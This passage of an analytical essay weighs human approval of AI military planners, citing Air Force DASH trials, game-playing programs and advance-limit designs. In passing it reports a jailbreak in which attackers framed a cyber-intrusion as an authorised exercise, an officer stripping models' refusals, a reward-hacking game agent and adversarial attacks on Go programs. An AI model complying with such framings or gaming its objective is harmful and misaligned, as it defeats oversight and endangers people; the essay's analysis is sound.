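An army that plans with AI gives its enemy a reason to feed it false information. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once a machine becomes good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will change the problem. He may invent tactics that are new to the machine, corrupt its data or pursue aims that nobody anticipated. Brenner (2026), who used to head US counterintelligence policy, adds in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that political forecasting is harder than weather forecasting because governments react to one another's moves. At the river, the enemy might move his fuel overnight and leave empty trucks at the depot. The planner would then wrongly predict that the brigade would be stranded, when it would in fact cross.

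Deception of this kind raises the share of bad machine plans above the share the army measured in tests. In the earlier invented figures, the reviewer who wrongly rejected 20 per cent of the good plans caused a net loss of 160 lives. If deception raises the number of bad plans from 20 to 30, the same reviewer saves a net 110 lives. But the empty trucks may fool her as well. If she catches 40 per cent of the bad plans rather than 50, her review causes a net loss of ten lives.

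The argument therefore depends on the officer being harder to deceive than the planner, or at least falling for different tricks. Brenner's examples don't establish that. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States flew no spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. The Soviet Union had never done anything like putting offensive missiles there, so CIA analysts concluded that it hadn't. Brenner says a system trained only on past data would tend to make this mistake, but in this case people made it. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it would. Another essay at War on the Rocks has better examples for defenders of review: American and Russian operators in the Cold War who dismissed warnings of attack because they judged from experience that the machine's conclusion made no sense. The essay adds that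 a supervisor without such experience is little help, and that automation tends to leave people with less of it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. They expect the enemy to attack human judgment too, with disinformation and by presenting targets that are morally harder to strike. They also expect more people to gain a say in each decision, which could cause paralysis and leave nobody clearly responsible.

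### What people on the spot know

People near the fighting notice things that no sensor records. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon to argue that software can't replace them. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers consider the setting and the child's behaviour, whereas a computer compares pixels with statistical patterns. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he thinks more data and computing power won't make up for the lack of judgment in close ground combat.

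He describes a mistake of his own. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight.

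The story shows that several sources can agree and still be wrong, which is also a reason for caution about Hill and Blair's proposal to trust a plan when several AI systems agree on it. But experienced people at the scene made the mistake, and no machine had recommended anything, so the story is not an example of people knowing better than a machine. Ramos grants that software flagging contradictions between the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. He would let a machine inform such a decision but not make it.

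Reed, a former volunteer in Ukraine, gives a closer example of local knowledge in *Keep the Human in the Loop*. He recalls serving in the forests of Kharkiv in the summer of 2022 with a drone that could drop grenades. He asked to attack a Russian observation post, and his platoon commander refused. The sector was quiet, and the commander said that killing the Russians would only bring revenge on his own men. A machine planner that scored the attack in isolation would probably have approved it, though one that modelled retaliation might not have. The story rests on Reed's word in his personal newsletter, and nobody can know whether revenge would have followed. Reed doesn't treat human judgment as reliably merciful, and he also recounts allegations that men in another unit he served with killed prisoners.

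Local knowledge improves a plan only if it reaches someone who can use it. The officer in the river example works in a headquarters, and a nurse in the town probably knows more about the hospital's generators than she does. If the officer hears about them early enough, she can enter the information into the planner and get a better list. This is a reason to consult people in the town before planning starts, but it supports a veto only when the facts arrive late or are hard to enter into the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that even junior soldiers will need to be able to question a prediction's data and reprogram the system when circumstances change, which is demanding for their rank.

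### Someone to answer for the deaths

All of these arguments would fail if trials showed that machine planners did better without a reviewer. Another argument for human approval would still hold, which is that when a plan kills people, someone must have decided on it and must be answerable for it, even if a machine acting alone would have killed fewer. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the pace of change is a problem for any rule based on the current state of technology. A rule based on responsibility avoids this problem. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* reports that in 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". They were talking about weapons, but a plan can also determine who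 is killed.

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians whom nobody meant to harm, there may be no one to convict. Lawyers call this an accountability gap. Bo (2025) explains in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that, under criminal law, a killing is not a war crime unless someone had the necessary intent or knowledge.

Heller (2023), a legal scholar, thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. Real soldiers make honest mistakes, and those are not war crimes either. He thinks the gap is a concern only if autonomous weapons widen it. Bo agrees that a gap already exists but doesn't think it is inevitable. Errors in AI-assisted war tend to come from a chain of people and machines, including programmers and the workers who label training data, and she wants the law to cover the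 whole chain. She also worries that the wrong person may be held responsible. At the river, an officer who signed the stranding plan might take the blame for a value of w that someone else had set.

The best reply to the argument for approval is that someone must answer for the deaths, but it can be whoever puts the system to use. An officer who orders a minefield chooses the place and knows what mines do, even though she doesn't choose who steps on them. A commander who hands the defence of the river to a planner could answer for the results in the same way. US policy already contains part of this idea. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted by the Mitchell Institute (2024), places a duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College's press, urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole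 engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

The reply can apply even to an attack that campaigners cite against autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, two years earlier. He argues that international law governs human decisions and doesn't cover this kind of killing. But he also quotes a Ukrainian drone maker as saying of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Someone who launches a weapon with that knowledge has made a decision that a court could examine.

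The reply is weaker when the person deploying the system can't foresee even roughly what it will do. If the planner cut the hospital's power, the commander could truthfully say she hadn't known it would. A legislature could make her liable anyway, as some laws make companies liable for accidents that weren't their fault, and the victims' families would then have someone to hold responsible. People who believe that someone must have considered these particular deaths beforehand would still object. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons, makes the related argument that there are moral limits on how far people should systematise collective violence, and points to the role of systematic killing in colonial wars and genocide.

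An officer responsible for a plan has to be able to give reasons for it. If she approves one she can't follow, she can say only that the software has been right before, and the commander who deployed it could have said the same. Responsibility therefore seems to justify requiring her approval only where she understands the plan. Requiring it may also lead to more deaths overall, as it did in the original river figures when she rejected too many good plans. Anyone who defends her role on grounds of responsibility has to say how many extra deaths they would accept to keep it, or explain why the number doesn't matter.

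## The argument for setting limits in advance instead of approving each decision

Both of these arguments concern what the officer at the river does with a finished plan. A third group of writers think her judgment comes too late by then to have much effect. They want people to set the aims, forbidden targets and acceptable losses and test the software beforehand, then audit what it did and withdraw it if it did badly. The idea is older than today's machine planners. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, concluded from recent battlefields that controlling only the "trigger pull" would not adequately protect civilians. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, in the Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, finds room for human control in designing a weapon, planning an operation and carrying out an attack. She thinks the planning stage gets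 the least attention.

### Approval at the last minute

In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Santoro (2026) argues that last-minute approval becomes less reliable as the stakes rise, which is when most people want more human control. An official who oversees traffic software can see its errors, reverse them and tolerate some delay, but a soldier in combat has less time and worse information, and can't reverse a strike.

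Santoro's example is a report that links a threat to a white van. A white van might carry explosives or groceries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten vans in a thousand carry explosives. One setting of the software flags nine of them along with fifty harmless vans. A stricter setting flags six of them and five harmless vans. Santoro wants the armed forces to settle the balance between missed bombs and dead civilians beforehand and build it into the software, so that tired soldiers don't have to weigh it for each van. Similarly, somebody has to choose w before a planner can rank plans for the river. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each decision. He thinks this satisfies the Pentagon's directive, which doesn't specify when people must exercise their judgment.

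He offers no experiment comparing the two arrangements. His argument also assumes an operator who has almost no time and knows no more than the system does, which doesn't describe the officer at the river.

### The triage trap

Even with plenty of time, an officer can judge only the plans she sees. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a way of working in which software determines which options reach a commander at all. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which an officer sees several targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. In the triage trap, she sees one target and can only approve it or turn it down. Training her to be more sceptical might correct the bias, but it wouldn't show her the targets the software left out.

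Suppose the planner at the river generates a thousand courses of action and shows the officer only the one that scores highest. With w at 0.4, the plan that strands the brigade scores 70. Another plan, with a 75 per cent chance of success and 15 expected deaths, scores 69. She might well prefer the plan with ten fewer expected deaths, but she never learns that it exists. Her veto is also less useful if her staff no longer draft plans of their own, because she then has nothing to put in place of the one she rejects.

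Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise, where he played on the enemy side. His team's software was following a man through hotel surveillance cameras. When the man left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise, the software ranked that camera's footage lower. Another sensor later suggested that he had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert offers this only as an illustration, and it involved finding one person rather than choosing between plans. But the analyst could correct the mistake because the footage was still available, and planning software could likewise keep its discarded plans where the officer can find them.

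### What people do at each level of autonomy

In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University describe how the human role changes across five levels as software takes over more of the work. Their views are their own, not the university's. The table condenses the five levels and adds an example from the river for each.

| Level | Human role | What people must do | At the river |
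|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Decides directly | Interpret and check the output | Software estimates the brigade's fuel |
| 2. Advisory | Decides, but relies on the software | Question its assumptions and logic | Software ranks stranding above bombing |
| 3. Supervisory | Oversees and can intervene | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews | Software runs the jamming and adjusts its timing |
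| 4. Conditional | Designs and authorises beforehand | Build in ethical limits and accountability | Software picks and carries out a plan for this crossing |
| 5. High | Sets strategy, away from the action | Test before use and limit use through doctrine | Software defends the whole valley |

The machine planner at the river is at level 2, with the officer fully in the loop. Yet Annett and Giordano expect the software to have narrowed her options before she starts to deliberate. They say early intelligence systems have already had this effect, but give no figures. They think the danger grows when people become less engaged, which needn't happen just because a system becomes more autonomous.

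### Four ways to do it

The most direct design is to approve limits beforehand and let the software choose within them. Deveraux proposes a checklist on which a staff would specify an autonomous weapon's flight paths, the areas it may attack, the targets permitted in each phase and how long it may operate without human contact. A division or larger headquarters might control the release of weapons that go deep into enemy territory, while brigades or battalions could release less controversial ones.

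The officer could limit plans in the same way. The day before, she might allow any plan with at most 30 expected deaths and at least a 75 per cent chance of success, and forbid attacks on the hospital or its supplies. If somebody set w too low, the planner would rank the bombing first, but the cap on deaths would still rule it out. But the rule about the hospital's supplies works only if the software has a record of what the depot supplies.

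Governments could also agree on limits by treaty. After the Geneva conference in November, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, Anews reports.

People who favour limits disagree about where to put them. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Annett and Giordano want to build the commander's intent into the software itself. They treat the software's behaviour as a mixture of slow components, which carry lasting things such as the commander's aims, and fast ones, which react to local conditions. A weighting function raises or lowers the influence of each component. They don't explain how a staff would translate "spare the hospital" into such a function, which seems the hardest part.

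Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, argued at the Modern War Institute in June 2026 that the binding check on an AI should be outside the AI itself. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got a model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. A separate mechanism, perhaps hardware-based, could block a forbidden action even after someone had deceived the model.

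Another design is to make the software show several different plans and the uncertainty of each. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must do this. At the river, the planner would have to show the bombing, the stranding and the plan with 15 expected deaths. For the stranding, it might give a range of 10 to 90 deaths, with 90 expected if the soldiers walk into the town. The rule would have to define "different", because otherwise three versions of the stranding plan could satisfy it. The wording also matters because, as Trabucco points out, an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent chance that a target is an enemy than to a 5 per cent chance that it isn't.

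Talbert would also hide the software's confidence until the reviewer has recorded her own view, and have her write one sentence explaining her decision. He admits that these steps take time and can become a formality. They would suit an officer who has six hours to decide much better than one who must review forty requests in ten minutes.

A third possibility is to send the officer only plans that are irreversible or would cause more than a set amount of harm. In Oktenli's version, a system could gather more sensor data on its own but would need a person's approval for a strike that risked irreversible harm. If no approval came within a fixed time, it would abort. At the river, the planner could start jamming at once, because it could stop later, but would have to ask before burning the fuel depot. If the officer didn't answer, the depot would survive and the brigade might cross, so aborting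 by default is not always safe.

Oktenli warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and a badly chosen threshold would miss this. The stranding plan causes 25 expected deaths over forty missions, or about 0.6 per mission. If the officer reviews only missions with five or more expected deaths, she may see none of the forty. The threshold therefore has to apply to the plan's total expected deaths.

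A death threshold still depends on the planner's own predictions. In the hundred invented crossings, the planner would probably have predicted about 25 deaths for the bad plans too, though each of them led to 100. With a threshold of 50, the officer would receive every proposal to bomb the bridge but none of the plans she most needed to stop. A rule about irreversible actions does better, since burning the depot is irreversible whether or not anyone remembers the generators.

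The last design is to check a random sample of plans afterwards. Deveraux expects that the Pentagon may have to rely more on audits if it can't make complex software explainable. He wants units to investigate unintended attacks and report them to a shared database, as military aviators do with accidents. A random sample would also include plans that nobody had complained about. If 20 of 100 plans are bad and auditors examine ten, they have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one bad plan. If only two are bad, the chance falls to 19 per cent.

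An audit comes too late for the people a bad plan has killed, but it could reveal that the planning software had predicted 25 deaths from a plan that killed 100. The army could then withdraw the software or tighten its limits. The auditors would need their own information. Annett and Giordano worry that commanders will judge an operation's results through the same data systems that shaped the decision, and those systems might have no record of the hospital. Sampling also requires many cases, and an army may carry out thousands of strikes in a war but only a few campaigns.

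### Situations nobody foresaw

Limits set in advance may not fit the situation a day later. Perhaps nobody thought of the generators, or the government opened surrender talks overnight. Santoro replies that people struggle with new situations too, and he sees no reason to expect one person under extreme pressure to do better than software trained on extensive data. This argument works well for the white van, but the officer at the river has six hours and a telephone, and can ask someone in the town what the depot supplies. Santoro also argues that any cue regular enough to guide a person could in principle go into a model, but somebody still has to think of including it.

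Designers can make the limits tighten as conditions worsen. In an August essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes a system that loses some of its permissions when smoke, decoys or jamming degrade its sensor data. He worries more about how the permissions are restored, because if a single good reading restores them all, an enemy may be able to produce that reading. Designers could restore permissions more slowly than they remove them, but this helps only with problems the sensors detect. Sensors with a clear view of the depot could still detect nothing about the generators.

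### Approval in bulk

Hill and Gerras listed approving decisions in bundles among the shortcuts that overloaded officers take. Setting limits in advance can look much the same, since one signature covers forty missions. But the officer should at least have had time to think about the limits, and they should rule out some plans. An army could test them against the planner's thousand candidate plans, and if they exclude none, the officer hasn't decided anything by signing.

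Deveraux partly invites the objection. He writes that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapons, give them missions and decide where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. But then "in the loop" would describe careful and careless commanders alike. His checklist and his requirement for trained, certified staff answer the objection better, because a commander can fail to meet them.

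In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, and defends it on grounds of military effectiveness. Depending on how Congress wrote it, such a minimum could prevent advance limits from fully replacing case-by-case approval.

Moving decisions earlier also spreads them among more people, which can make it harder to say who was responsible. Santoro would extend the distinctions military law already draws between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then bear more blame than one who followed the proper tests.

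### Delegating to people and to software

Commanders already set limits in advance when they delegate to people. In what the US Army calls mission command, a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. The officer might tell a captain to keep the brigade from crossing before dawn, and to do it without harming the hospital. She wouldn't approve each shot, but few people would say she had lost control of him. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* applies the same idea to machines. A commander might allow a system only to search a defined area, or also to destroy targets there if no civilians were present. The commander would remain responsible for the mission either way.

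In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force cyber officer, describes trying this approach with dozens of AI agents he runs in his basement. They buy underpriced computer hardware according to his instructions, and he loses money when they fail. He wants the Pentagon to start with small, year-long trials in intelligence and cyber operations, and not to let agents use physical force.

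The comparison has limits, and Nichols notes some of them himself. Army doctrine, as quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, calls for competent subordinates who share trust and understanding with their commander. A captain's record is a fair guide to what else he can do, but software's abilities are more uneven. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

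Copies of the same software can also fail together. If ten headquarters use one planner, it may overlook the generators in ten towns, whereas ten captains probably wouldn't all overlook them, though the army could also correct all ten copies at once. And when software fails there is nobody to punish, so Nichols places all the responsibility on the commander.

A captain can refuse an unethical order. A 2024 thesis, summarised in Air University's reading list *Mission Command*, warns that delegating to AI may remove this check. Some language models do refuse requests, but their refusals can be removed in a way that a captain's can't. Nichols removes those that get in the way of his agents' mission and then tests the models again.

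The captain also fills gaps in his orders. If he learned that the depot kept the hospital's generators running, he would probably call the officer before burning it, even if she had never mentioned fuel. She can give him short orders because she counts on this. With software, she would have to list the depot in advance or write a rule for when to call her, and she could do either only if she had foreseen the problem.

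## Whether machines find effective plans that humans would not

The case against human approval depends on machine planners finding effective plans that people would miss. Programs have done this in board and card games for at least ten years. In military planning, the published trials mostly show instead that software can draft workable plans very quickly.

### How a program gets past human habit

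The strongest game-playing programs tend to combine self-play with search. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and becomes slightly more likely to repeat the choices that led to a win. In search, the program looks some way ahead from each possible move during a game and compares the positions it reaches. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, explains that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used both. AlphaGo began by learning from games between people, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules.

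This training procedure does not favour moves that look sensible to people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI programs that surprised researchers, including one that draws on an interview with David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo. Silver describes training as millions of small discoveries, each building on earlier ones. Over 40 days, AlphaGo Zero discovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study.

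The best-known example comes from AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line from the edge that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the person placing stones for the program had made a mistake. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) reports that AlphaGo, which had a database of 30 million expert moves, put the chance of a person playing there at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. A Go expert with the power to veto moves might well have vetoed this one.

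Unlike Go players, who can see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards. If a player bets heavily only with excellent cards, her opponents will soon learn to fold, so she has to make some of the same bets with bad cards, in the right proportion. Libratus, a program that beat champion players in 2017, did this with bets of up to twenty times the pot. Top players didn't use such bets at the time, according to Dharna and colleagues. One of the players it beat told Wired that Libratus split its bets into as many as five sizes, which he thought no person could do.

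Armies have far more to hide than poker players. An opponent in Texas hold'em can have 1,326 different hands, while an opponent in Stratego, a board wargame in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, can have more than 10³³ arrangements. Until recently, the best people could still beat the best Stratego programs. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that changed this and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

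Ataraxos learned to arrange and move its pieces by playing 163 million games against itself. A separate network learned to guess what the opponent's hidden pieces are from the moves so far. Before each move, Ataraxos generates many plausible arrangements of those pieces, simulates its candidate moves against each one and averages the results. It then shifts its choice towards the moves that did well, while keeping some randomness so that the opponent can't predict its moves. This process takes a little over a second per move.

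Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. He could look for weaknesses between games, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against other players.

A newer program plays Generals.io, an online game in which players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained it for seven days on four graphics processors (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, though they still won 26% and 36% of their games against it.

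These scores show that programs can outplay people when much of the information is hidden, but a program can win without any unusual ideas. After losing to AlphaStar, which plays the computer strategy game StarCraft II, the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he had realised how much he relied on forcing opponents into mistakes. If a planner does better at the river because it never omits a fuel figure, its plans will look like good staff work, and the officer will have no special reason to reject them. The argument that she can't follow the best plans applies only to unusual ones, like move 37.

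### A shot that pilots aren't allowed to take

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest called AlphaDogfight, in which a program from Heron Systems fought an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator. Most accounts give the score as 5–0, for five simulated fights. Scharre gives 15–0 without explaining the count, though he may be counting something smaller than a fight. The human pilot lost every time by either count.

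The program often fired its gun while the two aircraft were racing towards each other. Training rules forbid pilots to take this shot because the aircraft may collide, and one fighter pilot called the precision it needs "almost impossible" for humans. The program learned the tactic through practice, without anyone programming it. But pilots already knew about the shot, so this was a different achievement from move 37, which hadn't occurred to anyone.

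Collisions in the simulator also endangered no one, and at worst a program lost the round. In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force let AI programs fly a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, and the programs had to follow the training rules. The flights showed that such programs could control a real fighter close to another one. They didn't test whether the forbidden shot would work outside a simulator, and the organisers didn't announce who won.

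### The Air Force's planning trials

The closest thing to a test of machine planners against military staff is a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each trial covers one part of the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In most of the trials, six companies and an in-house team of programmers built software for the task and tested it with serving personnel.

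| Trial | Task for the software | Published figures on the quality of plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List the possible actions against a target | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for each target | Errors about as common as people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
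| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Position and supply forces | None |

The official account of DASH-2 is *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that includes the host unit. She reports that the software answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The tools ranked their options, so an officer would have read only the top few. Reading all of one tool's options in an hour would have left 0.6 seconds for each.

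Officials gave different figures for the speed. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds and people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that recommendations came 16 times faster. The two men may have been timing different things.

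Claude also warned that some of the plans were not "completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that picked an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. Ohlund's statement that the software erred about as often as people is consistent with Claude's warning, because people also propose plans that won't work.

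DASH-2 produced some evidence that software widens people's choices. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. The trial made him consider satellites, which would keep the aircraft's crew out of danger. This option was new to him, but a Space Force officer would probably have suggested it. Whether a plan is unfamiliar to one person or to everyone matters for the argument about human approval, because an army can deal with one person's unfamiliarity by including someone from another service in the planning.

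### What 97 per cent viable means

DASH-3 came closest to the officer's situation at the river, because the software had to draft courses of action rather than match weapons to targets. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid, and the software took less than a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

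Ohlund gave several reservations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, which many of the people forgot or misremembered under pressure. Beforehand, the company with the best tool had also put the data into a consistent format and translated the written guidance for its software.

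So the software seems to have won largely through memory and speed. Those are advantages in a headquarters, where people are also tired and missing a specialist. But the trial provides little evidence of how the software would compare with a rested staff planning a familiar kind of operation. The comparison is also uneven, because 97 per cent is the best tool's score and 48 per cent is the figure for people in general. Neither account gives the scores of the other tools or of the best human team.

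Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. In their articles, neither Breaking Defense nor Henley says who the judges were, whether they knew which plans came from software, how many plans they saw or what a plan had to do to pass. In an earlier sprint that the U.S. Department of Defense described, battle managers examined each team's solutions, and members of the office running the project considered their speed and correctness. The Air Force may have judged its own project fairly, but outsiders can't check these judgments.

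A viable plan is one that could be carried out. Bombing the bridge and stranding the brigade are both viable, so the label doesn't help the officer choose between them. A planner could also score 97 per cent for viability with a hundred versions of the bombing plan. The Air Force would assess DASH-3 software on the speed, correctness and completeness of decisions and on user experience, not on originality, according to the request for proposals listed on BidNet Direct, a site that collects government tenders.

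The software had failed to account for cloud in DASH-2, but the simulation used for DASH-3 couldn't fully represent weather. The people running the trial announced its effects themselves, for instance by closing an airfield. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the software had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for use by planning staffs, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

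### Trials in 2026

The May 2026 trial, MASH, connected software from different companies so that one program's output became the next one's input. An officer said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. He credited the tool, though his team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes the trial's lead researcher on a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans during the second week, but gives no figures. The people using the tools also evaluated them and gave the developers feedback during the trial.

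In July the Air Force ran another DASH. It had sought proposals for software that could weigh trade-offs and assess an opponent's counter-moves, according to the procurement site G2Xchange. Such software is closer to what a planner at the river would need, because an enemy commander reacts to an attack on his fuel. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the host unit's veterans wrote the scenarios, which included rules of engagement that changed during the exercise. Ohlund said the trial focused on game theory and problems with no perfect answer. The official account again has no figures on how good the plans were.

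Army research is at an earlier stage. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) describes a system for exploring courses of action during live operations. The system is still in development, and he presents its first results as evidence that it is feasible. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) says the same of software that simulates ground combat and searches for better starting arrangements of the forces, but leaves open how a decision-maker should work with it. Neither paper claims that its system found a plan an experienced staff would have missed.

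### Beating a superhuman program

Go also provides the best evidence that a program can be far better than people and still have a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its most effective method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo tended to treat as safe until it was too late to save. The attack still worked when KataGo was given enough time to examine as many as ten million positions per move.

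One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He then convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs, even though the attack had been developed against KataGo. An army might keep its planner secret, but an enemy could perhaps practise on a similar commercial one.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by training it on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this kind of defence and two others. They trained a program on positions that people had constructed by hand, alternated repeatedly between training an attacker and a defender, and changed the design of the program's neural network. Some defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the improved program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one.

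Niemeijer's failure to find a similar weakness in Ataraxos is some evidence that it has none, because he had three weeks and was offered a cash bonus for each win. But he played only 20 games, far fewer than an attacking program could play in training, and people played KataGo for years without discovering the ring attack. A machine planner could pass every exercise against human officers and still lose to an enemy who had trained software to defeat it.

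Go is about the easiest setting in which to defend a program, because the rules never change, the board is small and developers can generate as many practice games as they like. An enemy can also change the inputs to a military planning program, as Goldfarb and Lindsay warned, which nobody can do on a Go board.

### Why a planner favours its simulator's mistakes

Unlike a Go program, which practises under exactly the rules it will face in a match, a military planning program practises in a simulator that leaves things out. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it will tend to pick one whose score is too high because of the simulator's mistakes. These mistakes can therefore do more harm than they would if they only spoiled some plans at random.

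Suppose a planner compares many plans, each really worth 60 points. The simulator's score for a plan is its true value plus an error, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the top score will be about 75 with ten plans, 85 with a hundred and 92 with a thousand, though the winning plan is still worth 60. Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimiser's curse. If one of the thousand plans were truly worth 75, it would usually rank below a plan worth 60 that had a large positive error.

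Running each simulation more times averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct for something the simulator omits, such as a hospital. At the river, with w at 0.4, stranding the brigade scores 70 and bombing the bridge scores 66. If burning the fuel kills the hospital's patients, and stranding the brigade really leads to 100 deaths, its true score is 40. The same omission inflates the score of every plan that burns the depot. A human staff might make this mistake in one plan, but a machine planner that searches a thousand may rank mostly plans that depend on it at the top.

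Programs that learn by trial and error behave in much the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that appeared to succeed at its task by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game. They argue that the same process produces both breakthroughs and exploits like this one. Their examples are a selection of striking cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such exploits occur.

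People build simulators from past experience and check them against it, so a simulator is probably least reliable for unconventional plans that nobody has tried. In Go, a strange move with a high score is probably a good move, because the program uses the exact rules of the game. In a war simulator, a strange plan may score highly because it is good or because the software has a gap, and the officer can't tell which from the score alone. No published trial has measured how often strange military plans turn out to be flawed.

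An army can reduce the problem by running the top plans through a second simulator, or by having officers play the enemy against them. Hill and Blair's comparison of independently built systems would also help, unless all the systems took their map from the same database and that database didn't show what the depot supplies.

### Where war differs from a game

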